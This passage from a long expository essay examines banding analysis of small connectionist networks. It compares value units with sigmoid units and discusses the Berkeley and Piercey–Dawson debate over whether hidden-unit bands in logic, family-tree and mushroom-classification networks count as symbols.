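| 0.6 | 0.32 | A and D, B and C | 96 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | C and D | 48 |

In the band at 1.00, both bits of one letter always equal the corresponding bits of the other. In the band at 0.32, the first bits are equal and the second bits are opposite.

The band at 0.75 is harder to describe. A and C differ only in their first bit, as do B and D, but A and B differ in both bits. An analyst would find one definite feature, that the two letters always have opposite first bits. C and D also have opposite first bits but are in a different band, so a complete description needs an "or": either the letters differ in the first bit alone, or one is A and the other is B.

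These pairs share a band because 0.6 − 0.3 happens to equal 0.3, not because they are logically related. If the larger weights were 0.7 and −0.7, the A and B pairs would move to a separate band at 0.60, while the others stayed at 0.75. The unit would still detect matching letters perfectly. An either/or band can therefore be a by-product of a unit whose main function depends on another band, and its members may have no deeper connection for an analyst to find.

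Bands of this kind occur in trained networks. Piercey and Dawson trained a value-unit network to answer questions about relatives in six family trees. One band held 24 questions, each asking for the husband or wife in a certain first-generation couple or for the father or mother of someone in the second generation. A coincidence among the weights could produce a band like this, but confirming that it did would require the trained weights.

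Cancelling weights also occur in networks of sigmoid units. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter that set out the standard learning rule, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network to decide whether a string of six bits was symmetric about its centre. The network solved the problem with two sigmoid hidden units after 1,208 presentations of each string. In each unit, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric string always had a net input of zero. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-strings a different sum, so only its own mirror image could cancel it. The weights of 0.3 and 0.6 in the same-letter detector work the same way with two bits.

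This solution surprised Rumelhart and colleagues, who had expected a less elegant one, but it needs two hidden units because a sigmoid unit can't respond selectively to a sum of zero. Both units had negative biases that kept them off when the string was symmetric. Their weights were identical except for sign, so an asymmetric string raised one unit's net input, turning it on, and lowered the other's. A single value unit could detect symmetry alone. With weights of 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1 and μ at 0, its activity would be 1.00 for every symmetric string and no higher than 0.04 for any other.

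Of the 64 possible strings, eight are symmetric and 56 are not. Each sigmoid hidden unit is on for 28 of the asymmetric strings and off for the other 28 and the eight symmetric ones. Its density plot would therefore have one group of 28 dots and another of 36, neither with a definite feature. The sigmoid network's method is easy to understand from the weights, and from the two units taken together, but an analyst who searched the bands of one unit at a time would miss it. The corresponding value unit would put all eight symmetric strings in one band, where each bit always equals its mirror image.

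Training encourages cancellation most directly in output units, where the extra term in the value-unit learning rule moves the net input to μ and no further. A sigmoid output unit has no such stopping point. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that it can't reach an activity of exactly 1 without infinitely large weights, which is why they generally used targets of 0.1 and 0.9. In hidden value units, training encourages cancellation only indirectly. A hidden unit's weights will cancel if the output units require it to respond the same way to several different inputs, as they do in the chord-naming networks, but the learning rule doesn't guarantee it.

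### Everything else near zero

A value unit's activity is below 0.01 whenever its net input is more than about 1.2 from μ. Beyond that distance, differences in net input hardly change the activity, so one large weight can keep the unit off. For example, if a bit with a weight of 6 is on, the unit stays off unless the other weights bring the net input back near μ.

Suppose a unit should respond only to arguments in which the connective is OR and the first letter of the first premise matches the letter of the conclusion. The first connective bit is 0 for OR and 1 for the other two connectives, so a weight of 6 on that bit rules the others out. Weights of 1.2, 2.4, −1.2 and −2.4 on the two letters, with μ at 0, rule out the mismatches. The unit then has an activity of 1.00 for 96 arguments and 0.01 or less for the remaining 480.

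The 480 arguments in the zero band have no definite feature in common. They include all 384 arguments with the wrong connective, half of which have matching letters, and 96 arguments with the right connective but different letters. An argument is rejected if it fails either condition, so the rejected arguments need not resemble each other. The more conditions a unit combines, the more varied the arguments in its zero band will be.

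This explains why so many bands near zero in the logic network, such as unit 3's largest, had no interpretation. In a particularly clear example from Piercey and Dawson's network, one hidden unit had a separate band of 52 questions for each of three families, while all 156 questions about the other three families fell into the band at zero.

A sigmoid unit's activation is close to 0 for very low sums and close to 1 for very high sums. A value unit's activation is close to zero in both cases, which often leaves only a small, selective set of patterns in its active bands. These patterns are likely to share several properties, and an analyst can usually ignore the large band at zero. A saturated sigmoid unit may instead leave the analyst with two large, varied groups.

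Some of this advantage could be illusory, because the inputs in a small band share more features by chance. A fair comparison of the two kinds of unit would have to account for the size of their bands as well as the number of features the inputs in each band share.

### Why sigmoid units drift towards 0 and 1

Rumelhart and colleagues noticed that their hidden units tended to take extreme values. They thought the shape of the sigmoid curve probably explained this, since larger net inputs of either sign push the activity towards 0 or 1. The slope of the curve, which scales each weight change, equals *a*(1 − *a*) for an activity of *a*. The slope is 0.25 when activity is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when activity is 0.99, so a unit's weights change most when its activity is in the middle of its range. They believed this helped make learning stable. Baluja also cites early research in which the activities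 of trained sigmoid units often clustered near their two extremes.

Saturation can merge separate bands. If the weights and bias of the sigmoid connective detector above were ten times as large, its activity would be 0.92 for NOT BOTH...AND and 0.00 for both IF...THEN and OR, so it would have two bands instead of three. The unit would still be interpretable, but its bands would show only whether the connective is NOT BOTH...AND, rather than which connective it is.

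The two specialised units in Medler and colleagues' sigmoid version of the logic network may be a similar case. In the 1995 network's coding, the first connective bit is 1 only for IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND, and the second is 1 only for IF...THEN and OR. These are the two pairs that the specialised units detected, one pair each. If both networks used the same coding, each sigmoid unit could have been responding to a single input bit. Distinguishing all three connectives would then require both units.

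Other sigmoid units have a clear function that a search for definite features would miss. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of input bits are on. One network had four inputs and four hidden units, and learned the task after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The number of hidden units that turned on equaled the number of inputs that were off. One hidden unit turned on when at most three inputs were on, another when at most two were, a third when at most one was, and the last only when none were.

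Each of these units is easy to describe, but "at most two inputs are on" is not a definite feature. Among the 11 patterns that satisfy it, no bit is constant and no two bits are always equal or always opposite. Berkeley's search would find no definite features in that band, or in the band of five patterns with three or four inputs on. The definition of a definite feature therefore favours the kind of property that value units tend to detect. When the method fails on a sigmoid unit, the unit may be uninterpretable, or it may simply respond to how many inputs are on.

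### A sigmoid unit with four levels

Sigmoid units don't always end up at 0 or 1. Rumelhart and colleagues built a task that forced a sigmoid unit to use intermediate values. The network received two bits and had to turn on a different one of four output units for each of the four possible inputs. Both input units were connected to a single hidden unit, which fed a second layer of four hidden units, which fed the outputs. All information about the input therefore had to pass through the single unit. If that unit had taken only two values, the network could have distinguished only two inputs.

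The network solved the problem after 5,226 presentations. Its single hidden unit had an activity of 0 for the input 10, 0.2 for 11, 0.6 for 00 and 1 for 01. The unit's two weights were fairly large and had opposite signs, so either input alone drove it to one of its extremes. When both inputs were on, the weights largely cancelled, leaving the unit at an intermediate level. The rounded activities imply that the bias, which this network added to the net input, was about 0.4 and that the two weights summed to about −1.8.

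A density plot would show four bands. The result shows that a sigmoid unit can learn several levels and that later units can use them. But each band would contain only one pattern, so there would be no shared property to discover. The levels were also necessary only because the architecture was unusual, and Rumelhart and colleagues remarked that small learning rates made intermediate values easier to obtain.

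They also found intermediate values in a less restricted network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. It had to turn on the output matching whichever input was on. Three hidden units can represent eight cases using only 0 and 1, and the networks often solved the problem that way, but in the published solution the hidden units also used 0.5. Sigmoid units can therefore have more than two bands even when two would be enough.

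*2-bit distributed-to-local with 1-unit bottleneck*, cybertronai's recent attempt to reproduce the four-level unit, shows how such levels can fail to develop. It left out the second hidden layer and connected the single hidden unit directly to the four outputs. Under ordinary training, none of the 30 runs succeeded at any of the learning rates and initial weight ranges tested. The two input weights became equal and opposite, so 00 and 11 had the same net input and the network could classify only three of the four inputs correctly.

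Those unsuccessful networks had developed a band with a definite feature, equal bits. Their hidden unit had one level for 10, another for 01 and a third for both 00 and 11. Equal bits cancel in the same way in a same-letter detector, but here this was the wrong solution because the task required the network to tell 00 and 11 apart. A sigmoid unit puts the equal-bit inputs at a level between those for 10 and 01, whereas a value unit with μ at 0 would put them at the top of the scale and the other two together in a lower band.

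Once the program added random changes to the weights whenever training stalled, all 30 runs classified every input correctly, and the hidden unit's four levels averaged 0.01, 0.32, 0.60 and 0.98. The gaps between these levels are weaker evidence of banding than they appear, because the program also changed the weights if any two levels were too close, and it didn't count a run as finished until all the levels were at least 0.10 apart. The failure rate without these changes may not apply to the original network, which had an extra layer to interpret the single unit's activity.

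### Analysing sigmoid networks

Gunay's software can plot both a unit's net input and its activity, and comparing the two plots helps to separate the causes of banding. Groups of patterns that already appear in the plot of net input come from the weights, while groups that appear only in the plot of activity come from the shape of the activation function.

The illustrative connective detector would have three bands in both plots. The same-letter detector would have seven groups in the plot of net input, at −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, but only four bands of activity, because the Gaussian curve gives the same activity to positive and negative differences of equal size. In the detector for OR with matching letters, the 480 arguments with activity near zero would spread over a wide range of net inputs, so an analyst could see which of them had failed because of the connective and which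 because of the letters.

For a saturated sigmoid unit, a plot of net input can separate bands of activity that have merged at 0 or 1. The connective detector with weights ten times as large has net inputs of 2.2, −8.7 and −10.9, so IF...THEN and OR are clearly separate again. These bands show what information reaches the unit, but the unit passes on only its activity, which is practically zero for both connectives, so later units can't make much use of the difference.

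The software can also group patterns without anyone marking bands. Gunay (2000), in *k-Means Clustering Analysis*, recommends this for networks with too many hidden units to mark the ranges by hand. The program treats each pattern's hidden-unit activities as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. The standard algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The analyst can then look for properties that the patterns in each group share.

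Clustering doesn't require gaps in any single unit's density plot, which makes it suitable for sigmoid networks. It could separate the symmetric strings in the 1986 network, for example, because they are the only ones that leave both hidden units off. But the algorithm always returns the number of groups requested, even if the data have no natural divisions. It also groups patterns by the activity of the whole layer, so the analyst still has to work out what each unit contributes.

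Berkeley and Gunay applied banding analysis to networks of sigmoid units in a 2004 paper. This suggests that Berkeley no longer thought the method was useful only for value units. To find out how much the Gaussian response matters, a researcher would need to train several networks of each kind on the same problems, look for bands between the two extremes, and compare the features in those bands with what chance would produce in bands of the same size. A single sigmoid network with readable bands would show that such bands are possible, but not how common they are.

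In *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, Dawson accepts that sigmoid networks are sometimes the better choice for interpretation, and cites a 2005 study he wrote with Graham. But he prefers value units because in his experience they have often been easier to interpret, and he counts the success of his music networks as further support. That success shows that value-unit networks can be interpreted, but not that sigmoid networks trained on the same tasks would have been harder to interpret. Dawson encourages other researchers to try different activation functions.

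A sigmoid unit should be easier to interpret than a Gaussian unit for at least one kind of task. Suppose a unit has to be on when at least two of four bits are on, and off otherwise. If a sigmoid unit has four weights of 10 and θ at 15, its activity is at least 0.99 when it should be on and at most 0.01 when it should be off, so it can be labeled "two or more".

No single value unit can do this to the usual standard of 0.9 for on and 0.1 for off, whatever its weights. The net input must be within 0.18 of μ when only the first two bits are on, and also when only the last two are on. With all four bits on, the net input is the sum of those two net inputs, and it too must be within 0.18 of μ. This is possible only if μ is within about 0.55 of zero. But when no bits are on, the net input is zero and the unit must be off, so μ must be at least 0.86 from zero. A network of value units would have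 to divide the task among several units, and an analyst would have to work out what those units do together to recover a rule that one sigmoid unit expresses directly.

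## The family-relations network and the dispute over what a band represents

The researchers who analysed the logic network agreed on how to find bands but later disagreed about what a band represents. Berkeley argued that the activity of a hidden unit might count as a symbol, like a word or a logical connective. Dawson and his colleague Darren Piercey thought this conclusion premature and responded with a network trained to name people's relatives. The disagreement affects how much an analyst can claim after labelling a band.

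### Berkeley's argument

Classical cognitive scientists explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols, much as a computer program operates on strings of characters. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that networks work at a lower level, whose elements he called subsymbols. A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit. A network typically has many subsymbols for each symbol in a symbolic theory, and they are the fine-grained constituents of that symbol. Subsymbols take part in numerical computation, and one step in a symbolic theory, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations in a network.

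Smolensky added that comparing the two kinds of theory often requires an analyst to combine subsymbols into symbols. Berkeley took this as a plan for research. If someone trained a network on a plainly symbolic problem and then analysed it in detail, the analysis would reveal what subsymbols are. The logic network met both conditions. He presented his argument in a 1997 talk and published it in 2000. It has three premises and a conclusion:

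1. A subsymbol is the activity of a single hidden unit, so each dot in a density plot shows one subsymbol.
2. Each dot in the plot of unit 8, the connective detector, designates the connective of one argument.
3. A pattern that designates something is a symbol.
4. The dots are therefore both subsymbols and symbols, and the two differ less than people had supposed.

The first premise uses only part of Smolensky's definition. He also held that a network's units correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. "The connective is OR" is a concept a logician would consciously use. One could therefore conclude that unit 8 is an ordinary local representation that happened to develop in a network, and is not evidence about subsymbols.

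The third premise comes from *Situated Action* (1993), where Vera and Simon wrote that patterns are symbols "when they can designate or denote". They were defending the classical tradition against the view that people and robots often respond directly to their surroundings without using internal symbols. In the same passage, they also require a system to be able to compare two symbols and behave differently depending on whether they match. It must be able to use a symbol to access what it stands for, and to build symbols into larger structures and store them in memory. Unit 8's activity affects later units, so the network can respond differently to different connectives. But the network stores nothing while it works, and it has no process for looking anything up.

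Vera and Simon applied their definition broadly. They called Rodney Brooks's mobile robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". The lowest layer of control in these robots adds up sonar readings to produce a force that steers the robot away from obstacles. LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* quotes a later passage in which Vera and Simon allow the activation of a neuron to be a symbol. By that standard, unit 8 would surely qualify. The same account reports the critic Philip Agre's complaint that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right." If Agre is right, the third premise is true, but in a sense that makes the conclusion uninformative, because almost any detector would be a symbol.

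### Symbols that combine

Vera and Simon had also counted ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle from camera images, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) disagreed in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*. According to Berkeley, they agreed that a symbol must designate something, but they called anything that designates a representation and required a symbol to have combinatorial power as well. They considered ALVINN's hidden units to be only "tuned filters".

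Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had made the same point about a program by Terry Regier that learned spatial prepositions such as "above" and "into". The program received cartoon images of two objects and output 1 when the right relation held between them. Touretzky valued it as a working demonstration of linguists' ideas about spatial prepositions, but said it contained no symbols. He wrote that symbols are the things whose composition produces "systematic, combinatorial representations", and that a detector for "above" does not compose with anything. Unit 8 is the same kind of detector, except that it has three levels instead of two.

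The words "John", "loves" and "Mary" can form two sentences with different meanings, and either sentence can become part of a longer one. The activities of unit 8 can't be combined in this way. A unit has only one activity at a time, so unit 8 could not register both connectives in "if A or B, then C", let alone which of them governs the other. The network could not be given that sentence anyway, because its input units have room for only one connective, in a fixed position.

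Berkeley accepts that the dots fail Touretzky and Pomerleau's condition, and he declines to choose between the two definitions. He therefore concludes that, if the broader definition is right, symbols and subsymbols may be closer than people had thought. He ends the talk with a bolder claim, that the logic network is suggestive evidence for a prima facie case that connectionist networks are in fact symbolic systems. That would follow only if the dispute over definitions had already been settled in favor of Vera and Simon's.

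### Six copies of a family tree

Piercey and Dawson adapted their task from one that Hinton had published in 1986. The network receives a person's name and a relationship, such as "Victoria, father", and has to produce the name of the relative. Each family has 12 members in three generations:

- Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria.
- Andrew and Christine have two children, James and Jennifer.
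- Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte.
- Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles.

This tree gives 52 questions with answers. Piercey and Dawson used six families with identical trees, for a total of 312 questions. The names below stand for the same positions in every family.

The network had 21 input units, six hidden units and nine output units, and all the hidden and output units were value units. Nine inputs identified the person, and the other 12 had one unit for each relationship. The output units used the same nine-bit code for names as the input units. For the first family, the question "Who is Victoria's father?" and its answer look like this:

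| Part of the code | Victoria (input) | Christopher (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 001 | 001 |
| Sex (1 is male) | 0 | 1 |
| Generation | 10 | 01 |
| Position within the generation | 010 | 001 |
| Relationship (father) | 000000100000 | none |

A husband and wife have the same position code, and the sex bit distinguishes them. Each position has its own bit so that one output can represent two people. For example, Colin has two aunts, Margaret (001) and Jennifer (100), so the correct output for his aunts is 101.

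Training began with weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and updated them after each question, with the questions in a new random order on every sweep. The network met the usual standard of accuracy after 2,734 sweeps, or about 853,000 presentations. The training set contained all 312 questions, so none were left to test whether the network could answer a question it had not seen.

All six hidden units had clear bands, 38 in total. Piercey and Dawson used the 1995 study's method to search the bands for definite features.

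| Hidden unit | Bands | Questions per band | What the bands hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 52 | One family each |
| 1 | 7 | 12 to 156 | Mostly lists, such as "Margaret's husband, Arthur's wife or Victoria's brother" |
| 2 | 5 | 12 to 240 | Short lists, and one large band with no definite features |
| 3 | 7 | 6 to 96 | Mostly lists, such as "a son of Christopher or Penelope, or of Victoria or James" |
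| 4 | 4 | 52 or 156 | Families 1, 5 and 6 separately; families 2, 3 and 4 together |
| 5 | 9 | 6 to 156 | All male relationships together; female ones divided among eight bands |

Units 0 and 4 respond only to the family, and the other four units do not respond to it. What those four learn about one family tree therefore applies to all six trees, which reduces how much the network has to learn. This is also why the four units' bands always hold a multiple of six questions.

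Units 0 and 4 have bands with simple labels, but most of the other bands are described by disjunctions (alternatives joined by "or"). Piercey and Dawson argue that such bands are much more like subsymbols than symbols, because nobody writing a symbolic theory of kinship would use a single term for "Margaret's husband, Arthur's wife or Victoria's brother". They add that bands as readable as those of the logic network are rare in other value-unit networks.

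### Finding Victoria's father

Piercey and Dawson had to explain how a network could name one person when most of its bands referred to groups. They proposed coarse coding, in which several imprecise detectors with overlapping ranges together represent something exactly. Suppose one detector responds to positions from 0 to 6 along a line, and another to positions from 4 to 10. If both respond, the position must be between 4 and 6, a range one third as wide as either detector's. Neuroscientists use the same idea to explain hyperacuity, in which a perceptual system is more accurate than any of its components.

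The question "Who is Victoria's father?" falls into the following bands of the four units that ignore the family.

| Unit and band | Questions in the band | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1-A | 156 | The relationship is neither aunt nor uncle |
| 2-B | 12 | Victoria's father or mother |
| 3-D | 36 | Andrew's wife, Christine's husband, or a parent of Victoria or James |
| 5-A | 156 | The relationship is nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband |

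Piercey and Dawson describe these numbers as counts of individuals, but they must be counts of questions, because six families of 12 have only 72 members. Within a family, the only person who fits all four descriptions is Christopher. If the question asks for Victoria's mother instead, the activity of unit 5 moves from band A to band H, which holds the questions about the mothers of Victoria and James. The other three bands stay the same, and the only person who fits is now Penelope. (The paper prints band H as belonging to the first generation, but nobody in that generation has a mother in the tree.)

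This example is less coarse than it looks, because band 2-B contains only two questions from each family, and both are also in bands 1-A and 3-D. If a question is in 2-B, those two bands add no information about it, and unit 5 only has to distinguish father from mother.

The question "Who is Christopher's son?" is a better illustration, because it falls in two bands that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer. Band B of unit 1 holds questions about the sons of Christopher and Penelope and about the aunts and uncles of Colin and Charlotte. Band C of unit 3 holds questions about the sons of Christopher and Penelope and of Victoria and James. The answer could be Arthur or a pair of aunts or uncles given only the first band, and Arthur or Colin given only the second, so Arthur is the only answer that fits both.

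### Bands described by their answers

The search for definite features uses only the input bits, so it describes each band by the questions in it. But the output units have to produce answers, and several of the bands are much easier to describe when the same questions are sorted by their answers.

Unit 2 is the clearest case. Its largest band, 2-A, has 240 questions and no definite features. Its other four bands together hold 12 questions from each family. The answer to every question listed for these bands is someone in the first generation, either a parent of someone in the second generation or a husband or wife in the first. Each family has only 12 such questions, so the four bands must contain all of them. Band 2-A therefore contains exactly the questions whose answers are in the second or third generation.

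Unit 1 has a similar pattern. According to the paper, the questions in band 1-A share only one feature, which is that they do not ask about aunts or uncles. But the other six bands together hold 26 questions from each family, which is also the number whose answers are in the second generation. The descriptions of those bands match these questions, except that the entry for band G also mentions the parents of Victoria and James. The worked example puts Victoria's parents in 1-A, and the counts match if James's parents are there too. If so, 1-A holds every question whose answer is in the first or third generation.

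Three of the hidden units then correspond neatly to three output units. The code for the first generation is 01, for the second 10 and for the third 11.

| Output unit | On when the answer is | Questions | Hidden band with the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex bit | Male | 156 | 5-A |
| First generation bit | In generation 2 or 3 | 240 | 2-A |
| Second generation bit | In generation 1 or 3 | 156 | 1-A |

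An output value unit could use this directly. If band 2-A lies near zero, as the large bands without definite features did in the logic network, an output unit with μ at 0 and a large weight from hidden unit 2 would be on for all 240 questions and off for the rest, without having to combine several imprecise signals. Piercey and Dawson published no weights, so this is a guess about how the trained network worked, but three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Coarse coding would still be necessary for the three position bits, as in the case of Christopher's son.

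This weakens one of Piercey and Dawson's arguments. They took the long disjunctions as a sign that the bands had no local interpretation. At least for these units, the disjunctions arise partly because the bands are described in terms of the question. "The answer is in the first generation" is a simple property that a symbolic theory of kinship could easily use.

### How the family bands combine

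Piercey and Dawson's main objection to Berkeley, which does not depend on disjunctions, is that he considered only what the bands represent and ignored how the network uses them, although Smolensky's definition of a subsymbol covers both. They make the same criticism of Vera and Simon, who held that any pairing of a situation with an action can be written as a "production", a rule of the form "if this, then do that". Such a rule can accurately summarize what a network does without describing the operations that produce the result.

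Piercey and Dawson use units 0 and 4 as their test case because the bands of these units have simple labels. The two units form a bottleneck that turns the three family bits at the input into two activities, from which the output units have to recover three bits. Piercey and Dawson argue that both activities are necessary. For a question about family 5, the activity of unit 4 falls in a band that contains only family 5, but they say that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the right family at the output.

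The order of unit 0's bands can explain why two units are needed, even though unit 0 already has a separate band for each family. If the letters run from low activity to high, as in the logic network, the bands and the required outputs are as follows.

| Unit 0 band | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| First family bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
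| Second family bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third family bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A value unit is on over a single continuous range of net inputs, so an output unit that received information about the family only from unit 0 could be on for a run of neighbouring bands but not for bands with gaps between them. The second family bit has to alternate from each band to the next, and the third has to be on for A, B and D but off for C. No choice of weights would let an output unit produce either bit from unit 0 alone. An analyst with the density plot can identify the family from unit 0 alone, but the output units also need unit 4.

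Because the activation function is Gaussian, a hidden unit's effect on an output unit also depends on the other signals the output unit receives. Suppose a hidden unit adds 0.5 to the output unit's net input. This raises the output unit's activity from 0.46 to 1.00 if the other signals have brought the net input to μ − 0.5, but lowers it from 1.00 to 0.46 if they have brought it to μ. A band with the same label can therefore turn an output unit on in one context and help turn it off in another.

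Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, treat combinatorial structure in representations as the distinguishing feature of a classical theory. As Piercey and Dawson quote them, a feature such as "has a handle" is not a constituent of the concept of a cup in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". The bands of units 0 and 4 are like the feature "has a handle". They help represent a family, but the network does not combine them into a larger expression in which each keeps its identity.

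Defenders of Berkeley could answer that Piercey and Dawson themselves describe the output units as intersecting sets of people, and that intersection is a logical "and" because the answer must satisfy both descriptions. If weighted sums reliably have this effect, a symbolic description of the network is accurate at a higher level, and Smolensky expected such descriptions to be useful. But an accurate description in terms of "and" would not meet Touretzky's condition. The network can't represent "the brother of Colin's mother" as a single question, because its inputs accept only one person and one relationship.

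The nine-bit names come closer to being symbols than any of the bands do. A researcher could ask the network for Colin's mother, copy the output code for Victoria into the input units, and then ask for her brother. The code would mean the same thing in the input as in the output. However, the researcher would be combining the two queries, and could not move any hidden-unit activity from place to place in this way.

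### Dawson and Piercey's objections and the logic network

In 2001 Dawson and Piercey published a longer reply to Berkeley that used two networks, including the logic network, and raised two objections. First, the local interpretation of a band is often hard to relate to the network's response until an analyst considers the bands of several units together. Second, what a band designates to an outside observer can differ from what it designates to the network's own output units.

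The first objection is true of the logic network, but it weakens Berkeley's case less than it seems to. Unit 8 shows that an argument's connective is IF...THEN, but not whether the argument is valid. Recognising a valid modus ponens takes a pattern of bands across the hidden layer. In the textbook rule, too, IF...THEN is only one of five conditions, and nobody would conclude from this that "if" is not a symbol. Dependence on other units counts against Berkeley only where a band's label is itself incomplete, as with band C of unit 3, whose listed features also fit many arguments in band A.

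The second objection is more serious, and it applies even to unit 8. Its bands for OR and IF...THEN have mean activities only 0.08 apart, while the band for NOT BOTH...AND is another 0.71 higher. An output unit's net input must change by at least 0.67 for its activity to fall from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1. If unit 8 had to cause this change alone, it would need a weight of about 0.9 to separate NOT BOTH...AND from IF...THEN, but more than 8 to separate IF...THEN from OR.

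With ordinary weights, the output units would respond to unit 8 mainly as a detector of NOT BOTH...AND, and would need other hidden units to help distinguish the other two connectives. This is quite possible, since several units in the network were sensitive to the connective. The label "connective detector" would still correctly describe what an observer can learn from unit 8, but it would overstate what the network does with that unit. The trained weights from unit 8 to the three output units would show which description fits better.

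Dawson and Piercey supported their objections by removing hidden units and recording the effects on the network's answers. Berkeley repeated these experiments and argued in a 2006 reply that the effects were an artefact of the threshold they had used to score the outputs. A damaged network often gives outputs that are close to neither 0 nor 1, so a researcher has to decide how close to the target an output must be to count as correct. When Berkeley used a threshold much closer to the one in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared.

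This reply removes much of the experimental support for applying the objections to the logic network. It does not affect the reasoning about the family units, which depends on the order of the bands and the shape of the Gaussian curve, not on a scoring threshold. It also makes comparing weights more attractive than further removals. An analyst can calculate a band's contribution to every output unit by multiplying the band's mean activity by the weights leaving the unit, without damaging the network.

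### Whether the network merely implements a classical theory

The dispute about symbols bears on an older complaint that connectionist networks are mere implementations of classical theories. A defender of classical theories can grant that a network solves a problem and still maintain that it is only one way to build a machine that follows a symbolic procedure. On this view, the procedure explains thinking, and the network would matter to someone studying the hardware of the brain but would add nothing to psychology.

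Dawson, Medler and Berkeley rejected this view in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*. They observed that all sides believed networks differed dramatically from classical models, but that connectionists rarely tested this belief by interpreting their networks. After applying the banding method, they concluded that a network's internal structure can look very classical, and that interpreting it can still provide a theory of cognition that cannot be dismissed as a mere implementation.

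These conclusions seem to conflict, and they are compatible only if a network can resemble a classical theory without following its procedure. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley explains the relevant distinction, which he takes from Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. In his example, pocket calculators and schoolchildren get the same products by different methods, so studying a calculator would be a poor way to learn how people multiply.

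The logic network appears to be only weakly equivalent to textbook logic, whereas a network that merely implemented textbook logic would be strongly equivalent to it. Its rule for modus ponens omits one of the textbook's conditions, and it accepts some arguments with OR by default. Analysts found these details by studying the bands, and a logician could not have predicted them from the textbook, so the network contributed something new to the theory.

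The best reply is that the network's rules are still rules, even though they are unfamiliar. A programmer could easily write a symbolic program that checks the network's four conditions and applies the same defaults. The differences show that the network does not implement the textbook's theory, but it could still implement another classical theory.

The missing condition is also weak evidence that the network uses a different method, since it reflects a gap in the training set. If the set had included "if A, then B; A; therefore not B", labelled as invalid, the network would have had to detect the difference, and its rule would presumably have been closer to the textbook rule. Berkeley suggests in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the traditional rules may be the only successful way to determine validity. If so, better training would make a network look more like an implementation of those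 rules.

Piercey and Dawson's account of how bands combine strengthens the 1997 paper's argument. The symbolic program would test its conditions one by one, whereas the output units add up graded activities, and each activity can have opposite effects in different contexts. Berkeley's argument in his talk that the bands resemble symbols is in tension with the paper he wrote with Dawson and Medler, because the more closely the bands resemble symbols, the easier it is to treat the network as a classical system.

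A classical theorist could still say that adding activities belongs to the hardware. In reply, a connectionist would need to show that the numerical details affect behaviour in ways the rules do not predict. Berkeley recommends comparing how systems perform on new data and on tasks outside their training. One test would be to train a value-unit network on some of the 576 logic problems, derive its rules from its bands, and use them to predict which of the remaining problems it will get wrong. If the rules predicted the errors, the classical theorist would have a good case for treating them as the whole theory. If the errors depended on how close an argument's activity lay to the edge of a band, the rules would explain only part of the network's behaviour.

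## Networks for mushroom classification, card selection and the balance scale

Dawson and his colleagues tested their method of analysis on a mushroom-classification network whose procedure was already known. They also trained networks on two tasks from psychology, Wason's card selection task and the balance scale. The balance scale is especially different from the logic problems because its inputs stand for quantities.

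### Edible by default

The mushroom problem comes from a data set that J. S. Schlimmer compiled in 1987. It contains 8,124 hypothetical descriptions of 23 kinds of mushroom, each listing 21 features such as odour, gill size and spore colour. One species can appear many times because its habitat or odour may vary. The data set has 4,208 descriptions of edible mushrooms and 3,916 of mushrooms that are poisonous or of unknown edibility.

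Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden value units and one output unit, which had to turn on for edible mushrooms. The network learned the task in 108 sweeps. All four hidden units had distinct bands, and almost all the bands had definite features. For example, two bands of hidden unit 1 contained only mushrooms with a foul odour.

Unit 2 was harder to label. The mushrooms in its band H shared narrow gills, a tapering stalk, a white veil, a single ring and several other features. But the bruised ones smelled of almond or anise, which marks them as edible, while the unbruised ones smelled foul or musty, which marks them as inedible.

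Long descriptions like this are to be expected when 8,124 cases come from only 23 species of mushroom. If a band contains the cases of a few species, its description will include every feature those species share, whether or not the unit's weights depend on it. The white veil may therefore reflect which species are in the band more than what the unit responds to.

Four band patterns covered all the edible mushrooms.

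| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

Dawson and Medler interpreted the first pattern as a default. About 97 percent of the edible mushrooms produced almost no activity in any hidden unit, and the network classified them as edible because it had detected no poisonous features.

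The training settings probably encouraged the network to classify mushrooms as edible by default. Dawson and Medler fixed μ at 0 for every hidden and output unit, and a value unit with μ at 0 is fully on when it receives no signal. The output unit therefore signalled "edible" from the start whenever the hidden units were off. If it had been trained to turn on for inedible mushrooms instead, the same setting would have favoured the opposite default.

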